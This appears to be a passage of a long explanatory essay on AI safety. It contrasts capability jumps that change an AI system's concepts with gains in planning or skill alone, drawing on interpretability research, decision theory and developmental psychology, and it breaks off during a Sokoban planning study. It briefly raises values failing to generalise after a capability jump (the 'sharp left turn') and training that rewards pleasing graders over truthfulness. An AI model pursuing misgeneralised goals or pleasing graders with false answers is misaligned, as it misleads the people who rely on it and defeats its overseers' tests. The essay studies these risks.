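# Capability jumps that change an AI's concepts and jumps in planning or skill alone

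## World models, values and planning in a learning agent

An AI system becomes more capable when it can do new tasks or does familiar ones more reliably. A large, fast gain in capability is a conceptual jump if it comes from new concepts or redrawn categories, such as those chemists adopted when they stopped sorting gases into kinds of "air" and began to speak of oxygen and nitrogen. It is a planning or skill jump if the system keeps the same concepts but uses them better, by looking further ahead, comparing more options or making fewer mistakes.

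The difference matters for AI safety because designers train dispositions into a system but can test them only at its current level of capability. If the system later becomes much more capable, whether those dispositions survive could depend on what changed.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions which tend to bring about some outcomes rather than others. It helps to describe one with three parts. A world model represents what exists and predicts what will happen; the stock of concepts and categories in which it does so is the agent's ontology. A value ranks the predicted outcomes. A search runs through possible plans and looks for one that ranks highly. Put together, they give a simple rule: choose the plan whose predicted outcome ranks highest. In symbols, the agent picks

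p* = the plan p in P that maximises V(M(p))

where

- P is the set of plans that the search gets round to considering,
- M(p) is the outcome that the world model predicts for plan p,
- V is the ranking of outcomes.

Execution skill comes on top of this. It governs how closely the events that follow resemble M(p*), the outcome the agent planned for.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot's world model predicts how a repair attempt would go and how likely the robot is to find an engineer. Its values rank fixing the machine or alerting an engineer above leaving the machine broken and telling nobody. Its search compares the two options.

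Suppose the robot improves. If it used to sort machines into "running" and "stopped" and now represents bearings, lubrication and wear, the change is conceptual, because both M and the vocabulary in which M describes outcomes have changed. If it still uses only "running" and "stopped" but can now compare repairs of thirty steps, up from three, then P has grown. If the only change is that its gripper drops fewer screws, the plan is the same and the result is closer to the prediction.

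None of these changes alters V directly. But V takes its input from M, so a ranking that the robot learned over "running" and "stopped" now receives descriptions in other terms. A larger P also gives V outcomes to rank that never came up in training. Either effect might cause problems.

Engineers build agents along these lines. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes one that has to reach a goal. An encoder compresses the agent's history of observations and actions into an internal code, z, and a learned model predicts how z will change under each action. The agent looks for the sequence of H actions that brings the predicted code closest to the goal's code, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. The encoder and predictive model together correspond to M, closeness to the goal corresponds to V, and the minimisation over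 action sequences is the search. A planning gain might come from raising H or from testing more sequences at the same H, whereas a conceptual gain would change what z can represent.

Good prediction alone does not guarantee a good ontology. In Zhu's example, an encoder maps every history to the same code, so the agent can predict the next code perfectly but can do nothing useful with it. An agent needs a code that keeps the information on which good decisions depend.

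Some agents have separate components for their world model, values and planning. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with separate neural networks for the dynamics of the environment, the immediate reward and the longer-run value. Its planner ranks each action by its predicted reward plus a discounted estimate of the value to come. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a descriptive world model from a normative planner, and notes that engineers can run different planners on one world model or swap the world model under one planner. In such systems, researchers can tell a conceptual gain from a planning gain mostly by checking which component was changed, but telling them apart is harder in language models.

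### How language models learn

Training a large language model begins with pretraining. The developer adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Predicting text draws on many other abilities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of multi-digit multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he is after the same job, it needs a model of what each of them believes and wants.

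Developers then train the base model further, often by reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces an answer or a series of actions, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores it. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, called the reward, is a signal used during training. It differs from a learned value, which is a disposition the model acquires through training to favour some outcomes or actions over others. If graders reward true answers but rarely notice when a pleasing answer is false, the same rewards are compatible with a disposition to answer truthfully or to please graders.

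Distillation is another method, and it is usually cheaper. The developer trains a weaker model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. This can use the same next-token prediction as pretraining, applied to the stronger model's text.

### One network, several roles

Nothing in these procedures installs a world model, a value and a search as separate components. Zhu explains how a single network can nevertheless take on several of the roles. Write an agent's experience as one long string: the task, an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. The probability of the next action and the observation after it then splits into two factors,

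p(action, next observation | history, task) = p(action | history, task) × p(next observation | history, action, task).

The factor for the action is a policy, a rule for what to do, and the factor for the next observation is a world model. A network that learns to predict such strings token by token is trained on both, in the same weights. Zhu cautions that a model that continues text plausibly may still predict badly when somebody intervenes in an unfamiliar way, or over long stretches of time.

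Some agents have no explicit world model at all. In model-free RL, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the agent learns the best action for each state directly from interaction with its environment. One might think that the three-part picture fails for such an agent. Richens and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently general agent, a world model is there anyway, encoded in its policy. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals and succeeds almost as often as the best possible agent would. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watch which one it pursues. Because the agent is competent, its choice reveals which goal was more likely to succeed, and enough such choices pin down the probability P that a given action leads from one state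 to another. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an event with probability one half and a failure rate of 10 percent, the bound is about 0.11 when goals run to 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 when they run to 201. So longer plans require a better world model. For an agent that aims only at the very next state, Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract anything useful. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to less general agents, and to settings with chance and incomplete information.

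The theorem is a reason to keep M in the schema even when nobody built it into the agent. It is less useful for understanding ontologies, because it takes the list of states as given and recovers the probabilities of moving between them. It doesn't show how the agent itself divides up its surroundings, or whether the agent does anything like a search when it acts. Zhu notes that RL can store the results of optimisation in a policy, which then picks actions without planning again.

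### Concepts and values inside a network

Researchers find out what concepts a network uses by examining its internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, meaning a particular weighted mixture of them. Researchers can measure the activity along this direction to see whether the concept is active, or shift the activity along it to change the model's behaviour. They have done so for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, among other concepts.

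A model seems to need many more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. According to the superposition hypothesis, concepts that rarely occur together can share those numbers as overlapping directions. Single neurons, the network's basic units, would then respond to unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activity as a few active items, called features, from a large dictionary.

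Researchers currently disagree about whether this detour is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that plain neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that much of the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One such neuron promotes the name John both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models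 and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Here the dispute is about what to count when comparing a model before and after a capability jump to see whether it has gained a concept. Counting neurons may give a different answer from counting directions or autoencoder features.

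V is harder to defend than M, because the schema treats it as a single ranking of all outcomes, and a trained network may not contain one. Shard theory is one alternative. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives the example of a person who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to see the friend, and creates an influence on later decisions that is active in similar situations. Udell and Noosphere89 describe these "shards" in neural networks, biological or artificial, as computations that steer behaviour when the context triggers them. Marks and colleagues instead locate values in the character that a language model simulates when it plays the helpful assistant.

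The evidence from behaviour is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as language models grow, their choices better fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a single numerical score. In a harder test, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 statements of outcomes, then had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should pick a statement at least as often when it gets better. GPT-5.4 kept the right order across all seven versions in 41 percent of cases without reasoning and 59 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54 and 74 percent, and Ajayi and colleagues tentatively suggest that distillation may be the reason.

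The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. Seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even 41 percent probably reflects a good deal of structure. Ties count as passes, though, which makes the test easier than the 1-in-5,040 figure implies. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's overall ranking of 50 outcomes stays mostly stable when its deployment context changes, but the rates at which it trades one outcome against another shift by large factors. V is therefore probably best treated as a rough summary of many dispositions that is good enough for broad comparisons but unreliable in the details.

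### What makes a gain a jump

A developer who tests a system and finds its behaviour acceptable relies on that finding until the next test. A gain in capability is a "jump" if it is large enough to make the finding a poor guide and arrives before the developer can test again and retrain. The same improvement could therefore be a jump for a company that tests once a year but not for one that tests every week.

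Capability scores can show how fast AI systems are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But these scores don't show what changed inside the models, and a smooth rise in scores is not evidence that the internal changes were smooth.

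Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found sudden improvements that the average error curve hid in a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model's average error levelled off early in training. They split the error by individual example and by direction of movement in the weights, then grouped examples that improved at the same moment. In the group with the highest share of carries, 97 percent of the sums required carrying a digit, against 51 percent when they grouped examples without splitting the error by direction. In over a third of the groups, the sudden improvement came after the overall curve had gone flat. The overall curve hides these improvements because many abrupt steps at different times add up to a gentle slope. The models had only 9 million weights for addition and 40 million for English text, so it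 is still unclear how common the pattern is in systems as large as current ones.

A model's concepts can also change while its test score stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares features across stages of pretraining and finds that detectors for particular tokens turn into detectors for whole grammatical classes after accuracy has stopped rising. Conversely, if a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model's score may jump when it makes slightly fewer mistakes at each step, even if it has learned no new concepts.

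The first remaining question is whether learned values are threatened by conceptual jumps, by jumps in planning or skill, or by both. A conceptual jump can leave an agent with goals that belong to a picture of the world it no longer has, which LessWrong, an online forum, calls an ontological crisis. A planning or skill jump lets the agent pursue its old goals much harder. The second question is whether the AI safety researcher Nate Soares distinguishes between these jumps in his "sharp left turn", the best-known argument about capability leaps, and whether his argument depends on the distinction. He predicts that at some point an AI's capabilities will generalise far beyond its training while its alignment, its fit with what its designers intended, does not.

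## What it is to gain a new concept

A child who learns to tell density from weight gains a new concept, because the child previously had no way of thinking about that difference. Learning that ice floats, by contrast, gives the child a new fact.

One way to make this exact is to treat an ontology as a partition of all the ways the world could be, described in as much detail as an outside observer could give. Two states share a cell if the agent cannot tell them apart using its concepts. Any category or proposition the agent can express is a cell or a combination of cells. Learning a fact changes the probabilities of the cells. Conceptual change alters the cells, so that the agent can express something that no combination of the old cells expressed, or can no longer express something it used to.

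On this definition, people do not gain a concept by coining a word for a combination they could already express, such as "seafood" for edible sea creatures. This is an idealisation, because a mathematical definition may take a century to find even though it uses only familiar terms and leaves the partition unchanged.

### Four changes to the category "fish"

Suppose a warden wants to protect fish, and by "fish" she means any creature of the sea, as English speakers once did. She sorts all animals into fish, such as cod, crabs and whales, and land animals, such as cows and beetles. The table shows what four kinds of learning would do to her categories.

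| Change | Her cells afterwards | Her old "fish" in the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Probability update | Fish; land animals | Fish |
| Refinement | Water-breathing fish; air-breathing fish; land animals | Water-breathing or air-breathing fish |
| Expansion | Fish; land animals; lake animals | Fish |
| Recategorisation | Ray-finned fish (cod); arthropods (crabs, beetles); mammals (whales, cows) | No combination matches |

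A person updates a probability when she hears an animal move in the dark, then hears a splash, and becomes more confident that it is a fish. She might refine a category when she notices that whales surface to breathe. She can recover the old category by ignoring the new distinction.

In an expansion, a person who had assumed that every animal lives in the sea or on land learns about pike, which live in fresh water. Her old category is intact, but she has never had to decide whether she cares about pike, and she can't settle that by recovering the category.

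Recategorisation is more damaging. When she learns to classify animals by descent, whales and cows fall into the same cell, so any combination of the new cells that includes whales also includes cows. She can either protect all mammals, including cattle, or leave whales unprotected. Crabs and beetles pose the same problem because they now share a cell too.

How much she loses depends on what else she keeps. If she still records where animals live, she can speak of "mammals that live in the sea", and the new scheme as a whole is a refinement of the old one. Real biology students are in this position. An agent loses the old category only if its new description drops habitat altogether, which might happen in a learning system if habitat no longer helped it predict anything. In intermediate cases, one can measure the loss by translating from the old ontology to the new one and back and checking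 how closely the result matches the starting point, as de Blanc does in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

### Why ordinary updating cannot add a concept

The standard account of rational learning is Bayesian. An agent gives each proposition a probability, and on learning that A is true, it moves to

P_new(B) = P(A and B) / P(A).

The formula applies only when B is a proposition that already has a probability. If the warden has never thought of lake animals, there is no P(lake animal). Adding the missing proposition to her list afterwards doesn't help much. Her probabilities for fish and land animals already add up to 1, so the new proposition has to start at zero. Since P(A and B) can never exceed P(B), no evidence will raise it.

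An agent can also be stuck at probability zero without lacking a concept. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and so bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. In their model, the doctors could conceive of a link between the bowls and the disease but treated it as impossible. Discovering the link makes them assign a positive probability to a state they could already conceive of, and adds no new conceivable states. So a failure of Bayesian updating isn't enough to show that someone needs a new concept.

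One popular fix is to add a catch-all proposition meaning "something I haven't thought of" and reserve a little probability for it. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense from the agent's own point of view, because to understand "none of the above" she would have to grasp the full set of possibilities, which she cannot do. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all and argues that all growth in awareness is refinement. On this view, the warden already had a category for "neither sea nor land", and the pike only splits it.

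On learned values, the two views are closer than this suggests. A reserve of probability lets the warden expect surprises, but she can't learn from it what a pike is or whether she should protect one.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø address what should happen to an agent's old beliefs when her list of possibilities grows. They start from acts and consequences, and define a state as a complete statement of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states, which include the original four. This is expansion, and their example is syphilis, which Europeans had not counted among the possible consequences of sex. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each original state splits in two. This is refinement, and the example is the nuclear chain reaction,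 a new way to produce the familiar consequences of electricity and explosions.

Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old states fixed. For any two old states s and t that the agent thought possible,

P(s) / P(t) = P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) after expansion,

P(s) / P(t) = P⁺(E(s)) / P⁺(E(t)) after refinement,

where P⁺ is the new probability and E(s) is the set of finer states into which s has split.

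Suppose the warden thought the animal in the dark was a fish with probability 0.6 and a land animal with probability 0.4. She then becomes aware of lake animals and gives that possibility a probability of 0.1. The rule requires her to scale the old probabilities down to 0.54 and 0.36, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If she later rules out lake animals, ordinary Bayesian updating returns her to 0.6 and 0.4, hence the name.

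Karni and Vierø derive the rule from what the agent would choose. Before the discovery, the warden is indifferent between a bet worth 2 units to her if the animal is a fish and a bet worth 3 units if it is a land animal, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Neither bet is worth anything to her if it is a lake animal. Karni and Vierø assume that learning of lake animals should not change her choice between bets that differ only on the old states. She must therefore remain indifferent, which requires her probabilities for fish and land animal to stay in the ratio 3 to 2.

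The rule does not determine the 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the model to discoveries that also rule out states the agent used to think possible.

A more serious limit is that the rule applies only if every old state has a counterpart in the new space. Expansion and refinement guarantee this, but recategorisation may not. If the warden's new scheme has dropped habitat, for example, it contains no event E(fish), so she can't keep that event's probability in proportion to any other.

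### Two cases with the same form

The rule has problems even where counterparts exist. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) describes a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. The guest knows of only one tenant, so "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" both get 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. If every old ratio must stay the same, those two propositions must remain equally probable, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

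The natural repair is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and lower both, for example to 0.4 each, with 0.2 for the newcomer. But if somebody believes that the tails side of a fair coin always shows a lion, and then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead, it would be absurd to lower the probability of heads. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and only the probability of the lion should fall.

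In both cases, two options start out equally probable, one of them has two descriptions that seem equivalent, and the discovery shows that the descriptions differ. In the flat case, the narrower description ("Bob") keeps its ratio to the alternative, whereas in the coin case the broader one ("tails") does. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to pairs of propositions to which the discovery is irrelevant as evidence. Mahtani shows that this version gives the right answer for the flat and the wrong one for the coin. No rule that uses only the old probabilities can get both cases right, because those probabilities are the same in each.

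Mahtani argues that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest who has often stayed in the flat would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised. In Mahtani's view, these dispositions determine how their probabilities should change. That is plausible for tenants and coins, where the person has all the concepts needed but hasn't put them together. But Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts and childhood learning, which are closer to what a conceptual jump would involve.

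In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by splitting the process into two stages. The agent first works out how the old possibilities fit into the new scheme and only then extends probabilities to it. This seems right for the warden too. She has to decide whether her old word "fish" corresponds to "lives in the sea" or "is related to cod" before she can ask how likely "fish" now is.

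Steele and Stefánsson argue, more radically, that growing awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities, because every possibility is now a longer description than before. They also argue that the beliefs it affects can't be clearly separated from those it leaves alone. In one of their examples, a filmgoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers. The thriller becomes more likely relative to the comedy, although the only change is that each old possibility has split in two.

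A defender might say that awareness first grows in a way that preserves the ratios, and that an ordinary inference follows. Steele and Stefánsson reply that only the new concept prompts the second step. If they are right, an agent's beliefs about an old category can shift even when that category is fully recoverable. For the warden, even a harmless-looking refinement of "fish" could change where she expects to find fish and which actions she thinks will protect them.

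### Conceptual change in children and in science

People do go through the more drastic kind of change. *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), by the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, describes experiments in which children were told that some animal had an unfamiliar internal organ and were asked which other things had one. Four-year-olds who heard that people have the organ extended it to other animals, but those who heard that dogs have it mostly did not. Ten-year-olds generalised from dogs about as readily as from people. Carey concluded that young children organise animals around their resemblance to people, and that older children's concept of an animal belongs to a different, biological theory.

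In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey describes cases where one early concept splits and others merge. Young children have a single notion that covers both weight and density, and they will say that a small piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. An adult cannot translate the child's "heavy" as either weight or density, because the child uses it for both. Young children also have no category of living thing that includes both animals and plants.

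*Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), by the philosopher Paul Thagard, applies similar ideas to the history of science. It ranks nine degrees of conceptual change. The mildest is adding an instance, such as deciding that a shape in the distance is a whale. Adding a new concept comes sixth. The two highest degrees are "branch jumping" and "tree switching". In branch jumping, a concept moves from one part of a hierarchy to another, as the Earth did when Copernicus classified it as a planet. In tree switching, the principle behind the whole hierarchy changes, as it did when Darwin based classification on common descent.

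Branch jumping and tree switching are easy to confuse in the case of the whale. Someone who sorts animals by whether they suckle their young might learn that whales do, and move them. This is a branch jump, because a new fact prompted the move and the sorting principle stayed the same. The warden switches trees because her reason for grouping animals has changed. She should therefore expect many other animals to move, including some she hasn't thought about yet.

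### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, most famously in *The Language of Thought* (1975), that nobody can learn a genuinely new concept. On this account, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what falls under it and testing that hypothesis against examples. A pupil who learns the word "mammal" must consider a hypothesis of the form "the word applies to all and only the things that are X". If X is a combination of concepts the pupil already has, the new concept adds no expressive power. If it isn't, the pupil must already have had the concept of a mammal to frame the hypothesis. Fodor concluded that concepts not built from others must be innate, or that experience triggers them by some process other than learning.

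The problem resembles the one for Bayesian updating. In both cases, a procedure for choosing among hypotheses has to take the hypotheses from somewhere.

Carey replies that learners can use symbols before they understand them. A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless string. The child works out what "one" means, then some months later "two", and then "three". Eventually the child notices that the next word in the string goes with one more object, and can then represent exactly seven things, which was impossible before. Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the child's evidence also fits a number system that loops back to the start after some point. To rule out such a system, the child seems to already need the idea of an endless series, which the process was meant to supply.

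Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reject the premise that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. A person may acquire the concept of a raccoon by noticing what raccoons typically look like and assuming that some hidden nature makes them look that way. The person ends up with a reliable way of tracking raccoons without ever having to consider a definition.

Training a neural network fits this second reply well, since adjusting the weights to reduce error doesn't require a hypothesis stated in concepts the network already has. Fodor could answer that this process isn't learning in the relevant sense, but whether it counts as learning makes no difference for AI safety. His objection is still partly right, because a network can only acquire concepts that some setting of its weights would compute, and in that weak sense its architecture contains them all from the start. But training can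 increase the number of distinctions the network actually draws.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

A language model may be able to rearrange its representations by reading a long prompt, without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long string of words by repeatedly moving from one word to a neighbouring one, then had Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B predict the next word from a prompt that didn't mention the grid.

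To see how the model arranged the words, they averaged its internal activity for each word over the most recent stretch of the prompt and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the prompt grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid. In a version with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer of the network, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, and at opposite ends in a late layer, as the ring required. Park and colleagues measured the fit by adding up the squared distances between neighbouring words,

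E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all neighbouring pairs i, j,

where hᵢ is the average activity for word i. E reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

A model can learn a new arrangement of concepts and keep the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the ordinary weekly circle still dominated the model's activity, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth directions of variation. With a long enough prompt, the model still followed the scrambled order well. This looks more like refinement than recategorisation, since both arrangements can be read from the model's activity.

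Researchers dispute whether the model has learned a new structure at all. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that a much simpler rule solves the task: if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, predict "bird" after "apple". Language models have attention heads known to do this, called induction heads. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads, out of 1,024 attention heads in the model, cut its accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Other heads blend each word's representation with that of the word before it, which in this task is always a neighbour on the grid. When Arditi took random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, one round produced a grid. So the map could be a by-product of copying. But this doesn't explain why the grid appears only late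 in the prompt, even though the blending heads are active from the start.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. When the mix was equal, they could recover both layouts from separate directions in the model's activity. They would expect pure copying to give a single blurred mixture instead. They also transplanted late-layer activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended on the same word, and the model's predictions switched almost entirely to the grid. The transplant is weaker evidence than it looks, because late activity largely encodes the coming prediction, however the model arrived at it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work side by side.

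A more direct test is whether a model can use the new arrangement for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that four open models, three from the Gemma 3 family and one from OLMo 2, formed the layouts. They then put the walk in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated it from the model's answer. The layouts were as good as before, but the models often failed to name a valid next word.

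In a second task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule such as "go two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. They got about 40 percent right on the four-by-four grid and did worse on most other layouts. When Lepori and colleagues included each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Those two were the leading models of 2025, and their successors may well do better.

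Researchers looking for conceptual jumps may find a new layout in a network's activity that an observer can read but the network doesn't use. For the network to have gained a concept in the sense that affects its choices, the new distinction must also change what the network predicts and does outside the task that produced it.

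## What it is to plan or execute better with the same concepts

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto target squares, one box at a time, and cannot pull them. Anyone can learn the concepts (wall, box, target, push) in a minute, but a single hard level can take an evening. Someone who works out the level makes a gain in planning alone. They have the same goal as before and describe the board in the same terms, but they have found a better plan.

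Suppose an agent picks the plan p in P with the highest V(M(p)). When only its planning or skill improves, V and the vocabulary in which M describes outcomes stay fixed. The agent may consider more plans, follow their consequences for more steps, make events match the chosen plan more closely, or do all this faster. It can also improve by learning new facts in its old vocabulary, such as which door is locked. This ordinary updating is neither kind of jump, though in practice it probably accompanies both.

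### Breadth, depth, reliability and speed

A planner with more breadth compares more alternatives. If a fraction q of the candidate plans would succeed and the agent draws N of them at random, the chance that at least one is good is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If one plan in a hundred works, an agent that draws ten plans has about a 10 percent chance of drawing at least one that works. The chance rises to 63 percent with a hundred draws and 99 percent with five hundred. The agent still has to recognise the good plan, so extra breadth does little for an agent that predicts or ranks outcomes badly. Best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a scorer keeps one, adds breadth and changes almost nothing else.

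Breadth can't replace depth, which is how many steps ahead the agent looks. Suppose one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. An agent that looks only one move ahead will make that push even if it compares every possible move. To avoid it, the agent has to look far enough ahead to reach the point where the keeper needs to enter the corridor.

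Planning further ahead takes much more computation. With four moves available at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves and about 10³⁰ sequences of fifty, so a planner that looks far ahead has to rule out most of them without checking each one. A rule such as "never push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target" eliminates a huge number of sequences at once. The rule only combines terms the player already had, so learning it doesn't add a concept, though it may feel that way.

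Reliability concerns how well the agent carries out its plan. If each step succeeds with probability s and any slip is fatal, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is

n₅₀ = ln 2 / (−ln s),

which is about 69 steps for s = 0.99 and about 693 for s = 0.999. An agent that slips a tenth as often can therefore manage tasks ten times as long, even if its plans are no better. The same arithmetic limits depth, because a world model that predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99 gets a whole 69-step forecast right only half the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their slips, so they can usually manage longer tasks than the formula suggests.

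Speed adds nothing in Sokoban, where the board changes only when the player moves. It matters when there is a deadline or an opponent, because the agent can use the time it saves to search more broadly or deeply. A faster agent also does more between inspections.

### Having the concepts without the conclusion

Someone who knows what a prime number is may not know whether 2,047 is one. It isn't, since 23 × 89 = 2,047, and the person already had every concept needed to work that out. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The standard Bayesian agent is logically omniscient because P(B) must be at least P(A) whenever A entails B, so an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem. Real agents aren't logically omniscient because working out consequences takes time and memory.

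If an ontology is treated as a partition of the ways the world could be, it cannot represent the discovery of the factors of 2,047. That number is composite in every possible world, so finding its factors neither moves probability between the partition's cells nor redraws them. But the discovery could be very useful to someone who needs the factors to break a code.

Similarly, the rules and starting position of a Sokoban level determine whether it is solvable, but the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that solves every level in polynomial time, so an agent has a lot of room to improve without any new concept.

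A surprising plan or proof is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a new concept, because the agent may have combined existing concepts in a way the observer had not considered. Being able to write the result in the old vocabulary doesn't rule out a new concept either, because an agent may use a new concept to find a proof and then write the proof without it. To tell whether the agent used a new concept, researchers need evidence about how it arrived at the result.

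In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a related distinction between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it. For Boden, a conceptual space is a style of thinking, such as tonal music, with rules that generate its possible products. Exploring the space means finding products that the rules already allowed. Transforming it means changing a rule, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden's examples of transformation include Schoenberg's abandonment of the home key and Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists thought in terms of open chains.

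Exploration corresponds well to better search, but transformation is a looser notion than conceptual change. Chemists before Kekulé already had the concepts of atoms and bonds, which are enough to describe "six carbon atoms, each bonded to the next and the last to the first". They had not been considering such structures. On the partition definition, Kekulé widened the search, although the chemistry that grew out of the ring later brought new concepts. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized Boden's account in 2006 and separated the rules that define a space from the strategy for moving around in it. An agent can transform either, so even a radical break with the past may be a change in search alone.

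### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is an unusually clean case because researchers can freeze a trained network's weights, give it more time and examine its internal computations. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network in 2019 to test whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in world model or search procedure. Its three layers run three times before every move, and its memory is a grid that matches the board. The trained agent solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start, called "thinking steps", while the network keeps computing.

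Better results after a pause suggest planning but could have another cause. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for the plan itself. They used RL to train an agent of this design on levels with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board, and it solved 97.3 percent of unseen levels of the same kind. They then guessed two concepts a planner might use. For each square, one concept gives the direction from which the keeper will next step onto it, and the other gives the direction in which the keeper will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never".

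Bush and colleagues labeled each square according to how the agent played the rest of the level. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's activity, to predict each square's label from the activity at that square. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. The decoded directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Probes for the move the agent would make in n steps did only slightly better than their baseline. The agent seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list of moves.

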